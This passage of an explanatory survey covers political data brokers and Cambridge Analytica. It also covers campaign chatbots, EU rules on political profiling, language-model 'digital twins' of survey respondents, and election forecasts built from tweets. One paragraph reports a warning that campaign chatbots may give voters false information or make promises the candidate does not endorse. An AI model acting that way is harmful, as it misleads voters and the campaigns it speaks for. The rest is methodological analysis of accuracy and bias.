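| Men aged 25 to 54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
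| Aged 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

The brokers did worse than chance at identifying men. One reason seems to be that families share computers. In households with children, only 37.2% of the people labelled male were men, compared with 51.4% in households without children. Accuracy ranged from 25.7% for the worst broker to 62.7% for the best, and an advertiser would have had no easy way to tell which brokers were more accurate.

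The comparison with chance has weaknesses, because the chance figures describe the online population rather than the survey panel. If the panel had fewer men than women, the brokers would look worse at finding men than they were. For most brokers the researchers could check only men aged 25 to 44, although the 26.5% chance figure covers ages up to 54, which may also have made the comparison too harsh. A loose definition probably made the interest segments look more accurate, since anyone who played, followed, watched or wanted to read about a sport counted as interested in sports.

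Adverts reached their targets more often when companies that buy advertising space ran the whole campaign. Neumann and colleagues asked six of these companies to show a charity advert to Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the adverts reached such men (range 40% to 72%). The companies could choose websites as well as data sources, so some of this success may have come from picking sites that men visit. The researchers measured the results with a different service, which used Facebook data, so they can't say exactly how much the companies improved on the brokers' labels.

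Reaching the right person 59% of the time is 2.2 times the 26.5% expected by chance. An advertiser would need about 3,770 randomly placed advertisements to reach 1,000 men of the right age, but only about 1,700 targeted ones. Targeting therefore saves money only if a targeted advertisement costs less than 2.2 times as much as a random one. For the 25 to 34 segment, the break-even price increase is 43%. The researchers concluded that brokers' segments often cost more than they are worth, except where advertising space is expensive and the data fee adds little to the price.

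In a later audit, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests with 15 brokers and linked the accuracy and coverage of profiles to people's socio-economic status. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann and Tucker studied advertisers trying to reach people who make decisions about company computing. Advertisers did better when they used demographic data they had collected themselves, or the subject of the web page where the ad appeared, than when they bought brokers' segments. Nickerson and Rogers had similarly found that the most useful information for political campaigns came from voters' own dealings with the campaign.

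### What Cambridge Analytica took and built

Cambridge Analytica, a part of the British company SCL that worked for Republican candidates in the United States, claimed to have far more revealing data. The best evidence about it comes from two regulators. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection authority, sent Parliament a final letter on its investigation after examining 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. The FTC (2019), the American consumer protection agency, brought a complaint against the company.

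The data came from an app made by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. Users took a personality quiz and gave the app access to their Facebook accounts. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends. The FTC counted about 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million friends. The ICO gives about 300,000 users worldwide and cites Facebook's estimate that the app collected data about up to 87 million people. The FTC also found that the app falsely told users it would not collect information that identified them.

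In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell SCL the data, or scores derived from it. Kogan trained a model on the app users' quiz answers and Likes, much as the Facebook Likes studies had, and applied it to the users' friends. SCL then matched the results with its own files by name, date of birth and location. It began with 2.1 million American voters that autumn and eventually had about 30 million.

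SCL's other data was mostly ordinary. The ICO found a list of some of the datasets the company held in September 2015. These were the main ones with a count for each person.

| Dataset | People | Data points per person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Voter files from two vendors | 160 million | about 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | about 500 |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
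| Facebook Likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Personality scores and similar measures | 30 million | 10 |

SCL claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Even a person who appeared in all five datasets would have had about 4,100, and most people would have had fewer because the Facebook data covered only 30 million. The ICO thought the claim might have been an exaggeration. Most of the data points were consumer details of a kind that adds little to a prediction of how someone will vote.

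The company's methods were ordinary too. Its analysts downloaded free software libraries, tried several standard models and kept whichever predicted best. They scored people on how often they voted, which party they probably supported and their personality. They also predicted who would like pages such as "the Bible", "National Rifle Association" and "Re-elect President Obama in 2012". They used the scores to group similar people who might receive the same advertisement.

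The ICO found that the models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but thought they were likely to be much less accurate for anyone else. It reports no held-out test, so the lower accuracy for other people is a judgment, but academic studies make it a reasonable one. Internal messages showed that some of the company's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public.

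### What was used in 2016

The records are much less clear about how campaigns used the Facebook data. According to the FTC, the company matched personality scores with voter records and used them in its profiling and advertising services. The ICO understood that some of the data had been used in political campaigns, and suspected that this included campaigning in the 2016 presidential election. It also found signs that the company had used similar models with data from the Republican National Committee. But it could not determine from the digital evidence whether any campaign had used specific data from Kogan, or which data.

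The two regulators' findings carry different weight. The ICO reviewed Cambridge Analytica's files, although several senior figures refused to be interviewed. The National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* explains that the FTC could treat its allegations as facts because the company never answered the complaint.

Many people in Britain suspected that the company had helped to win the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The ICO concluded that the company was not involved beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave. Kogan had sold SCL data on American voters, which would have been useless in the referendum. Some evidence suggested that SCL and Kogan's company had intended to target British voters in 2014, but they seem not to have done so.

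Both regulators found that Cambridge Analytica had broken the law on data and consumer protection, but neither established whether it had changed anyone's vote. An experiment could have measured that effect, but Hersh told a Senate committee in 2018 that he knew of none published by Cambridge Analytica or Facebook. In later written answers, he added that Christopher Wylie, the company's former research director, had told the same committee that its data was a weapon but had given no test results to support this.

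Hersh doubted that the personality scores were useful, because Likes are only loosely related to personality, and personality is only loosely related to whether a political message will persuade someone. If those correlations were 0.3 and 0.2, and Likes were informative only through personality, the score's correlation with persuadability would be 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, which would explain less than half a percent of the variation in it. The company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, had described choosing voters who were likely to turn out but whose preference was unclear, then fitting a message about guns to their personality. Hersh objected that an unclear preference usually means the campaign lacks information, and is a poor sign that the voter is open to persuasion.

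Likes can also reveal people's politics directly, which may have been the most useful part of the data. Hersh accepted that the ideology people state on Facebook would help campaigns recognise supporters in states that do not record voters' party affiliation. Campaigns could then more easily decide whom to remind to vote, a more modest aim than using psychology to change minds.

He called his own scepticism highly uncertain, and proof that the company moved votes is lacking partly because some of the evidence remains unexamined. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2020 that it had been unable to obtain the company's internal communications, which British authorities had seized. Elizabeth Denham, the head of the ICO, told a UK Parliament committee that the senators had never asked her office for them. A former member of the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair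 complained in the Byline Times (2020) that the ICO's letter was too narrow, in particular because it did not address a Channel 4 News report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter black Americans from voting.

### AI text conversations in the 2026 midterms

Chatbots that hold conversations by text message gave campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections a new way to collect information directly from voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported four days before the vote that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with them. A campaign gives a large language model approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. The chatbot records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used one. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted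 more voters to feel that someone was listening.

Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day. Nickerson and Rogers estimated that a volunteer can reach 10 to 15 people an hour by phone, so 3,000 phone conversations would take 200 to 300 hours of volunteers' time. Asking people has usually been the expensive step in producing voter scores. A campaign that can question far more voters has less need to infer their opinions from age and address, and can use the answers to improve its estimates for everyone else. But people who chat with a campaign's software probably differ from those who ignore it, so a model trained only on their replies could be wrong about the rest.

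Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the candidate does not endorse. A human volunteer can do the same, but usually speaks to only one household at a time.

AI is also entering the software that campaign staff use. Campaigns & Elections, a trade publication for political consultants, reports that NGP VAN, which supplied some of the Democratic data in Hersh's book, wants campaigns to chat with its database of contacts. The publication has also run advice to abandon "fancy models" and choose voters the old-fashioned way, so consultants still disagree about how much the models add.

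### Laws on political profiling

The American case against Cambridge Analytica did not make political profiling illegal. The FTC acted because the company had deceived people about what its app collected, and a company that told the truth could have built the same scores. British regulators had wider powers under data protection law. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and a court case over SCL's failure to comply with an ICO order ended in a fine of £18,000. Nix received a seven-year ban from serving as a company director.

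European parties had begun to copy American methods by around 2018, when Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues wrote *Online Political Microtargeting*. The article found that microtargeting was not yet widespread in Europe, but that parties were hiring American specialists. Britain's Conservatives employed Jim Messina, who had advised Obama, and the Dutch Greens hired the American firm Blue State Digital.

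In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2024/900 requires labels on political advertisements and restricts the use of personal data to target them online. Most of it has applied since 10 October 2025. An advertiser may use only data collected from the person concerned, and only with that person's explicit consent to its use in political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on especially sensitive data, including political opinions, religion and ethnic origin. These rules would prohibit most of what Cambridge Analytica did with friends' data, and they make it hard to use brokers' segments or American-style support scores in online political advertising.

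Before the rules took effect, Google and Meta both announced that they would stop carrying political advertising in the EU, saying the requirements were too difficult to apply. This went further than the law required, because it also removed advertisements that used no personal data. Parties could still post on their own pages and canvass door to door, and the targeting rules do not cover canvassers' address lists.

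The United States has no equivalent federal law, but states can make voter data more expensive to hold or sell. In 2026 Campaigns & Elections reported that a New Jersey law had political data brokers "on edge", with the complaint "It would cost us millions" quoted in the headline. Legislators have mixed motives when they write such rules, since they use the same data to get elected. Hersh found evidence that politicians had passed laws requiring officials to collect personal details about voters explicitly so that campaigns could use them.

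## Language models that answer as particular people

The campaign chatbots of 2026 ask voters what they think. Some researchers instead give a large language model a description of a person and ask it how that person would answer a survey or vote. The description may be a few demographic facts, the person's answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of an interview. If it comes from one real individual, researchers often call the result a digital twin. A twin is supposed to answer any question, including ones the person has never been asked, unlike models that only guess a writer's party from their posts.

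### From a backstory to a two-hour interview

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the same American election surveys as Kim and Zilinsky. For each respondent they wrote a first-person backstory giving race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, churchgoing and a few other facts. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name as the next words. They call a set of imitation respondents a "silicon sample".

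The backstories correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. If GPT-3 has learned how a vote V depends on a background B, researchers can take the mix of backgrounds from a representative survey instead of from the internet:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

The model estimates P(V | B), the probability of vote V given background B, and the survey provides P(B), the share of people with that background.

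| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican share, survey | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Individual votes matched, everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Individual votes matched, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Individual votes matched, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The backstories included party identification, and Kim and Zilinsky's models were right for about 90% of voters with that information. GPT-3 therefore did about as well as an ordinary statistical model, without being trained on the survey. For independents, GPT-3 was little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues claimed only that the answers of a large group should have the right distribution, not that the method could simulate a specific individual.

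Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer followed a sociologists' script to speak with each of them for about two hours. It asked for their life story and their views on matters such as race and policing. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The people and their simulated versions answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes and circumstances. Both groups also took a personality test and played five economic games, in which the human players could win money.

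### Scoring a twin against the person's own retest

Participants answered everything again two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, they repeated their first answer 81% of the time, while their twins matched it 69% of the time. Park and colleagues divided 69% by 81% and reported a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85. They did this because people's answers vary with mood, attention and second thoughts, and a twin shouldn't be penalised for missing an answer that the person would not have repeated.

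However, a twin's accuracy can exceed the retest rate. Suppose someone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question and reports it correctly 90% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time, because both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. A twin that always gave the settled view would match either answer 90% of the time and score 1.10 (90% divided by 82%).

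More seriously, dividing by the retest rate makes even very crude predictions look good. In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and included the result of predicting that everyone would give the most common answer to each question.

| Prediction based on | Same answer | Divided by retest rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
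| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A method that ignores the individual scores 0.75. Demographics close about a twentieth of the gap between that score and the retest rate, the interview closes half, and the combination closes two thirds. Information about the individual therefore produces a substantial gain.

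Some of the model's accuracy comes from answers contained in the interviews. Participants directly answered about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the transcript was also redundant, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of the text.

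The interviews did not help with the economic games, which measure behavior rather than self-description. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices differed from those of the people they modeled by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, depending on the information supplied. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Participants' choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21.

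### How 75% accuracy can go with a correlation of 0.2

Toubia, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University (2025) built twins from questionnaires instead of interviews. Their dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, covers more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions on their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. In an initial test, twins based on these answers were 72% accurate on held-out questions, or 88% of the retest rate. But the test didn't show whether a demographic sketch would have done as well.

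Largely the same researchers then ran a harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants to 19 new studies and compared 1,784 of them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

To score accuracy, they divided the gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

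| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 because near misses earn partial credit. Hundreds of personal answers improved on demographics by 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did raise the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The model had a small positive correlation even with no personal information, because some studies showed different versions of a question to different people.)

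High accuracy and low correlation can coexist when most people give the same answer. Suppose that 90 of 100 people say yes to a question, and that their twins also say yes 90 times:

| | Person says yes | Person says no |
|---|---:|---:|
| Twin says yes | 83 | 7 |
| Twin says no | 7 | 3 |

The twins give the right answer for 86 people, but the correlation is only 0.22 because just three of the ten people they predicted would say no did so. As in the job-loss example, predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right for more people, 90.

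The same thing happened in Argyle and colleagues' results for 2012. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of black respondents, who voted overwhelmingly for Barack Obama, and 82% of white respondents. But its predictions correlated less strongly with the votes of black respondents (0.71) than with those of white respondents (0.87).

Correlation can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with more data might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order.

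Correlations were lower for political outcomes and where people had reason to give a socially acceptable answer. They were higher for personality and questions about technology. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

These results look much worse than Park and colleagues', partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Park's team calculated them across questions for each person, so a model can score well partly by predicting that nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others. But this method can't explain why interviews raised the rate of exact matches by nine percentage points over demographics. A newer model is one possible reason, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version they tested had a correlation above 0.232. The questions probably matter more. The General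 Social Survey covers work, religion and long-held attitudes, which people discuss when they tell their life story, whereas many of the Columbia studies tested reactions to something new.

### Group averages and the people behind them

Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group's average, but the twins' errors often go in the same direction. In the Columbia studies, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers roughly calculated that a random sample of about ten people would have given an equally good estimate.

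Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about individuals and groups separately in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They used a Dutch panel that questions the same people year after year. Models predicted how 500 members answered the panel's regular questions in 2023, using varying amounts of background facts and answers from before 2023. GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 47.8% of the time with no information about the person and 50.7% of the time with 34 background facts. The best result, 53.6%, came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which received a summary of the person's earlier answers and the full text of the most relevant ones.

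The improvement was larger for groups. The distance between the model's spread of answers and the real one fell from 0.53 to about 0.30 on a standard measure where 0 means identical. The twins came closest on family, religion, and politics and values. This is consistent with the weak political results from Columbia, because a model can get the share of people holding each opinion roughly right and still assign the opinions to the wrong people. When Jia and colleagues separately sorted the people and the twins into types by their answers, the two sets of types had almost nothing in common.

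The twins also lacked the most obvious clue, the person's previous answer to the same question, because the earlier answers they were given came from one-off surveys. A company that regularly asks a panel the same question could reuse last year's answer, and the study doesn't show whether a twin would predict this year's answer more accurately.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicts the answers of groups only. It measures error by total variation distance, the share of people who would have to change their answer for the predicted and real distributions to match. On held-out questions from the kinds of survey it was trained on, the paper's specialised model had an error of 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for using the national figures for every group. The gain is small because groups within a country mostly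 answer alike. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the specialised model, with an error of 3.3% against 4.7%.

Simulated twins can match a population's average opinion and still misrepresent how opinions vary within it. In Park and colleagues' revision, the answers of twins based on demographics varied only 70% as much as people's answers. The twins' attitudes also followed ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.26 among the participants. Adding interviews and survey answers improved these figures to 87% and 0.38. A campaign that relied on such twins would underestimate how many conservatives hold some liberal opinions and how many liberals hold some conservative ones, although these may be the voters it most wants to reach. It would also overestimate the effect of its messages. Across five social science experiments, the best twins exaggerated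 treatment effects by a median factor of 4.9.

### Votes predicted from a profile

Votes are a good test of the method because the real totals are known. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with ordinary statistical methods, using a survey of the 2017 German federal election. Each model predicted whether a respondent had voted for a particular main party, for a small party, or not at all. Each respondent's profile covered demographics, religion, ideology, party identification, and views on immigration and inequality.

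When the researchers could train on 80% of the respondents, conventional classifiers did as well as small language models given additional training on the same data. Both clearly beat GPT-4o, which received only a profile and a question. Prompting was attractive only when less than 5% of the survey was available for training. GPT-4o predicted too many votes for the parties furthest to the left and right, and it rarely predicted that someone had not voted. Party identification was again the most useful fact by far. When the researchers shuffled it between respondents, a logistic regression's accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points, roughly four times as much as when they shuffled age.

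The language models' general knowledge was more useful when the survey sample was poor. The larger of the small language models predicted the whole electorate better than the classifiers did when trained only on students, who made up 6% of respondents. But with samples this skewed, even the best models often had an average F1 across parties below 0.6.

Additional training can also help a language model predict preferences that ideology doesn't determine. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well models could predict which of two policy proposals individual Brazilians would choose. The proposals came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main rivals for the presidency in 2022. The models beat a rule based on people's stated political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants' choices of Lula's proposals, every model was right at least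 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do.

Other studies predict only totals. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the Czech parliamentary election of 2021. They described 3,880 survey respondents to four OpenAI models in Czech, using ten facts such as age, education, district and household income but no political opinions. For each respondent, the model gave a probability of voting and a probability of choosing each party. Multiplying the probability of voting by the probability for a party gives that person's contribution to the party's total. Suppose one person has an 80% chance of voting and, if they vote, a 50% chance of choosing the populist party ANO. For a second person, the chances are 40% and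 20%. ANO then receives 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48 votes out of an expected 1.2, or 40%.

The best models missed each party's share by about 2.5 percentage points on average, similar to the error in the last polls before the election. Across nine options, this means that about 11% of the predicted votes would have to move to another option to match the result. Neruda and colleagues did not assume that the individual predictions were accurate. They cite tests in which language models got only 30% to 40% of individual survey answers right.

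Their method works only if the errors cancel out, which a political slant in the model would prevent. DAPLab, a Columbia laboratory, reports that richer descriptions of simulated people can make results more progressive. The problem may depend on where the descriptions come from, since Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in twins built from real people's interviews and answers.

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) suspected that language models contain better information about voters than their answers reveal. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, they examined the internal workings of seven models for elections in six countries. A language model processes text in layers, and part of each layer's output is a weighted sum:

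output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The v's are fixed lists of numbers, and each makes certain words more or less likely to come next. The m's depend on the text and determine how strongly each v contributes. The researchers first used parties' published positions on issues to find the v's associated with each party. They kept a v only if reversing the sign of its contribution made the party's name less likely. Next they gave the model descriptions of voters, each in ten different wordings, and recorded the m's. They then averaged the m's over all voters with the same characteristic, such as an age group, to estimate how strongly that group leaned towards each party.

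These internal estimates were often closer to real surveys than the probabilities the models gave for each party's name. The gains were most consistent for demographic characteristics in the United States and Britain, and uneven elsewhere. Some of the reported gains depend on using the internal estimate wherever it turned out to be closer to the survey, which a forecaster couldn't know in advance. Ball and colleagues suggest using the internal estimate when the model's stated probabilities are spread widely across the categories. They compared only groups, so the study doesn't show whether the internal signals would help predict one person's vote. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Predicts Voting Decisions* (2026), Allmendinger describes the method as a complement to surveys and says surveys remain indispensable for under-represented groups.

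### When the model has already read the result

If a language model is trained after an election, its training data probably includes the result and many articles on who voted for whom. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make recall look like prediction. Neruda and colleagues tested for it by asking their models for the Czech result. GPT-4.1's answers were off by an average of 0.5 points per party, compared with 2.5 in the best simulations. All four models were trained on data running to October 2023 or later, at least two years after the vote. The simulation adds detail about regions and types of voter, but its national total is no evidence that the method could have forecast the election, and the researchers don't claim that it could.

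Holtdirk and colleagues argue that leakage had little influence on their German results, because models that had memorised the outcome should have produced simulated totals close to the real ones, and these models did not. The Czech study weakens this argument. GPT-4.1 could recall the Czech result almost perfectly when asked directly, but did not reproduce it when answering as thousands of separate voters. A model may therefore have been trained on a result even if its simulated voters get the total wrong.

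Leakage can affect experiments too. Many people keep whatever option a form has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study showed a strong default effect in a widely published experiment but none in a newly designed one.

The cleanest test uses an election held after the model's training data ends. GPT-3's data ended in 2019, yet its predictions matched 89% of individual votes in the 2020 presidential election, slightly more than in 2012 or 2016. It could therefore connect Democrats with Joe Biden and Republicans with Donald Trump without data on the result. It was less accurate on the total, overestimating Trump's share among the survey's respondents by 6 points, after underestimating the Republican's share by 1.3 points in 2012 and 4.5 points in 2016. The missing election coverage may not be the only reason, because the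 2020 backstories also lacked two facts used in the earlier years, the person's state and their feelings about the American flag. An error of 6 points in one candidate's share changes the margin between two candidates by 12 points, which is enough to pick the wrong winner in most presidential elections.

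## Forecasting elections from the behaviour of populations

GPT-3 matched most individual votes in 2020 but got the total wrong. An election forecaster needs an accurate total and can tolerate many mistakes about individual voters, as long as the mistakes cancel out.

### When individual errors cancel

Suppose that 52% of voters support the leading candidate and 48% support her rival, and that a classifier guesses each voter's choice from their digital traces. The share of voters it assigns to the leader is

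0.52 × a + 0.48 × (1 − b)

where a is the proportion of the leader's voters it gets right and b is the proportion of the rival's voters it gets right. The first term counts the leader's voters whom it recognises. The second counts the rival's voters whom it mistakes for hers.

| Right for leader's voters | Right for rival's voters | Leader's voters recognised | Rival's voters mistaken for hers | Leader's reported share |
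|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 70% | 36.4% | 14.4% | 50.8% |
| 65% | 75% | 33.8% | 12.0% | 45.8% |

The first classifier mislabels 15.6% of the electorate as voting against the leader and 14.4% as voting for her. These errors nearly cancel, so it understates her lead but still predicts the right winner. The second mislabels 18.2% as voting against her and only 12% as voting for her, so it predicts the wrong winner. Both label about 70% of individuals correctly, so a test of individual accuracy would not show which forecast to trust.

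Scoring more people improves only the first classifier's forecasts. With a random sample of 1,000 voters, it would predict the right winner about 69% of the time, and with 10,000 about 95%. The second would be right less than 1% of the time with 1,000 voters, and a larger sample would make a wrong prediction even more likely.

A forecaster who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true 52%, as in the job-loss example. But a correction based on wrong error rates can increase the error. If the forecaster believes the second classifier is right 70% of the time for both sides, the same calculation turns 45.8% into 39.5%.

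The sample can also be biased even if every label is correct. If the leader's supporters are 20% less likely than her rival's to post online, she will have only 46.4% of the supporters in the sample. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2023) point out that errors about individuals shrink when researchers combine data on many people, but that the total can still be wrong if people's political choices affect whether they appear in the data.

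### Counting tweets and searches

Early forecasts from social media mostly ignored this problem. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) counted about 100,000 tweets that mentioned German parties or their politicians before the federal election of September 2009. Each party's share of the mentions was close to its share of the vote, with an average error of 1.65 percentage points. Tumasjan and colleagues published this result after the election.

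Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012) replied in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009* that Tumasjan and colleagues had counted only the parties already in parliament. The Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet freedom, would have come first in their count if they had included it, although it received only 2% of the vote. The error also depended on which days the researchers counted. Such choices are easy to make well once the result is known, so a real test requires researchers to make them before the vote.

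A signal that predicts well at first can also stop working, as happened with Google Flu Trends. Google launched the service in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches, using a model fitted to official figures on visits to doctors. In the winter of 2012–13, it estimated about twice as many visits for flu-like illness as the official figures showed. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, suggested that some of the search terms in the model had merely followed the seasons. Google had also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting further searches, and this changed what people typed. A simple projection from official figures a few weeks old was more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

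This kind of drift is harder to correct in election forecasting. Flu forecasters get new official figures every week, but election forecasters may get a national result only once every four years, and the platform and its users can change greatly in between.

### Turning accounts into survey answers

In *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, Cerina and Duch (2024) attribute the failure of earlier Twitter forecasts partly to how researchers built their samples. Cerina and Duch treat each account as a person who has not answered a survey, and use a language model to fill in the answers. Unlike synthetic respondents, the accounts belong to real people and contain recent posts.

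They first applied the method to the 2020 presidential election, in a study that *Royal Society Open Science* published in March 2026. During the campaign they collected tweets mentioning Trump or Biden. Later they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the profile and ten recent tweets of each of 4,459 users and asked it to infer the person's age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, state, 2016 vote and 2020 choice. Paid workers labelled the same sample for comparison.

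The labels show that totals can be similar even when the labels for individuals differ. Among 3,537 users with both labels, the workers predicted that 354 would stay at home and GPT-3.5 predicted that 366 would, but only 71 people were in both groups. The two sets of labels also gave similar totals for Biden and for Trump. Nobody knew how the users had voted, so this agreement doesn't prove that either set was right.

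Both sets contained more than twice as many Biden voters as Trump voters, so a simple count would have predicted a Biden landslide. Cerina and Duch corrected for this with multilevel regression and post-stratification. They divided the electorate into 117,844 types of person by state, demographics and 2016 vote, and used the labelled accounts to estimate how each type would vote. They then weighted each estimate by how many people of that type were in the population, on the same principle that Argyle and colleagues had used for GPT-3's answers.

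For example, suppose a sample contains 80 graduates, 60% of whom support a candidate, and 20 non-graduates, 40% of whom do. Her raw support is 56%. If graduates make up only half of the electorate, weighting the sample to match lowers her support to 50%.

If Democrats are more likely to tweet than otherwise similar Republicans, reweighting by type cannot correct for the difference. Cerina and Duch therefore added a second correction, which requires an estimate of each party's national support. They took this estimate from FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections mainly from polls, so their state estimates depend partly on the polling that those estimates might replace.

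The forecast based on tweets typically missed the gap between the two parties' shares in each state by 6 percentage points, compared with 5 points for FiveThirtyEight's forecast. A simpler method, adding the national change since 2016 to each state's 2016 result, had an error of 3 points, but it used the true national change, which nobody knew before the vote. The tweets contained some new information, since they explained 22% of the differences between states in how far the Democratic vote moved, compared with 62% for FiveThirtyEight's forecast.

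The error rose to 10 points when Cerina and Duch used a larger sample of 30,154 accounts but gave GPT-3.5 as few as five tweets for each. The model's 90% uncertainty ranges contained the true gap in only 14% of states, compared with 65% for the smaller sample. Cerina and Duch attribute the worse results to poorer labels, and the larger sample also narrowed the uncertainty ranges around wrong estimates.

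This was a reconstruction made with GPT-3.5, whose training data ran to September 2021 and so included the election result. Cerina and Duch think it implausible that the model adjusted thousands of separate labels to fit that result, but they accept that its presence in the training data probably affected the labels.

### The same method before the 2024 vote

Cerina (2025) reports a much better test in *PoSSUM*. He published five polls during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a version of GPT-4o trained on data up to October 2023. He split the search effort evenly between accounts discussing the candidates and accounts discussing popular topics of the day, so that the sample would include people less interested in politics. The final poll used about 1,050 accounts and covered 17 to 26 October.

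The poll gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and named the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, counting Washington, DC. Copying the 2020 winners would have been right in 45, because most states vote for the same party every time. Six states switched to Trump, and the poll called all of them correctly except Nevada.

Even those five do not prove that the method detected much about particular states. The poll estimated that the national margin had moved 2.5 points towards Trump since 2020. Adding 2.5 points to his 2020 margin in every state would also have given the right winner in 50 contests, missing Michigan instead of Nevada. The poll's ranking of the seven closest states was no better than chance.

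The actual national movement was 5.9 points. The poll's estimate implied that Harris would win the popular vote by about 2 points, but Trump won it by about 1.5. The poll's typical error in a state's margin was 7.3 points overall and about 3 in the seven closest states. The larger errors were mostly in safe states, where they didn't affect the predicted winner.

Cerina compared these errors with those of 137 polling organisations, each in the places where it had polled. His poll was about as accurate as the average pollster. Its error was 0.5 points smaller than that of *The New York Times* and Siena College and 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's, but 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's. Part of its success came from underestimating Trump by less than most of the highly rated pollsters did.

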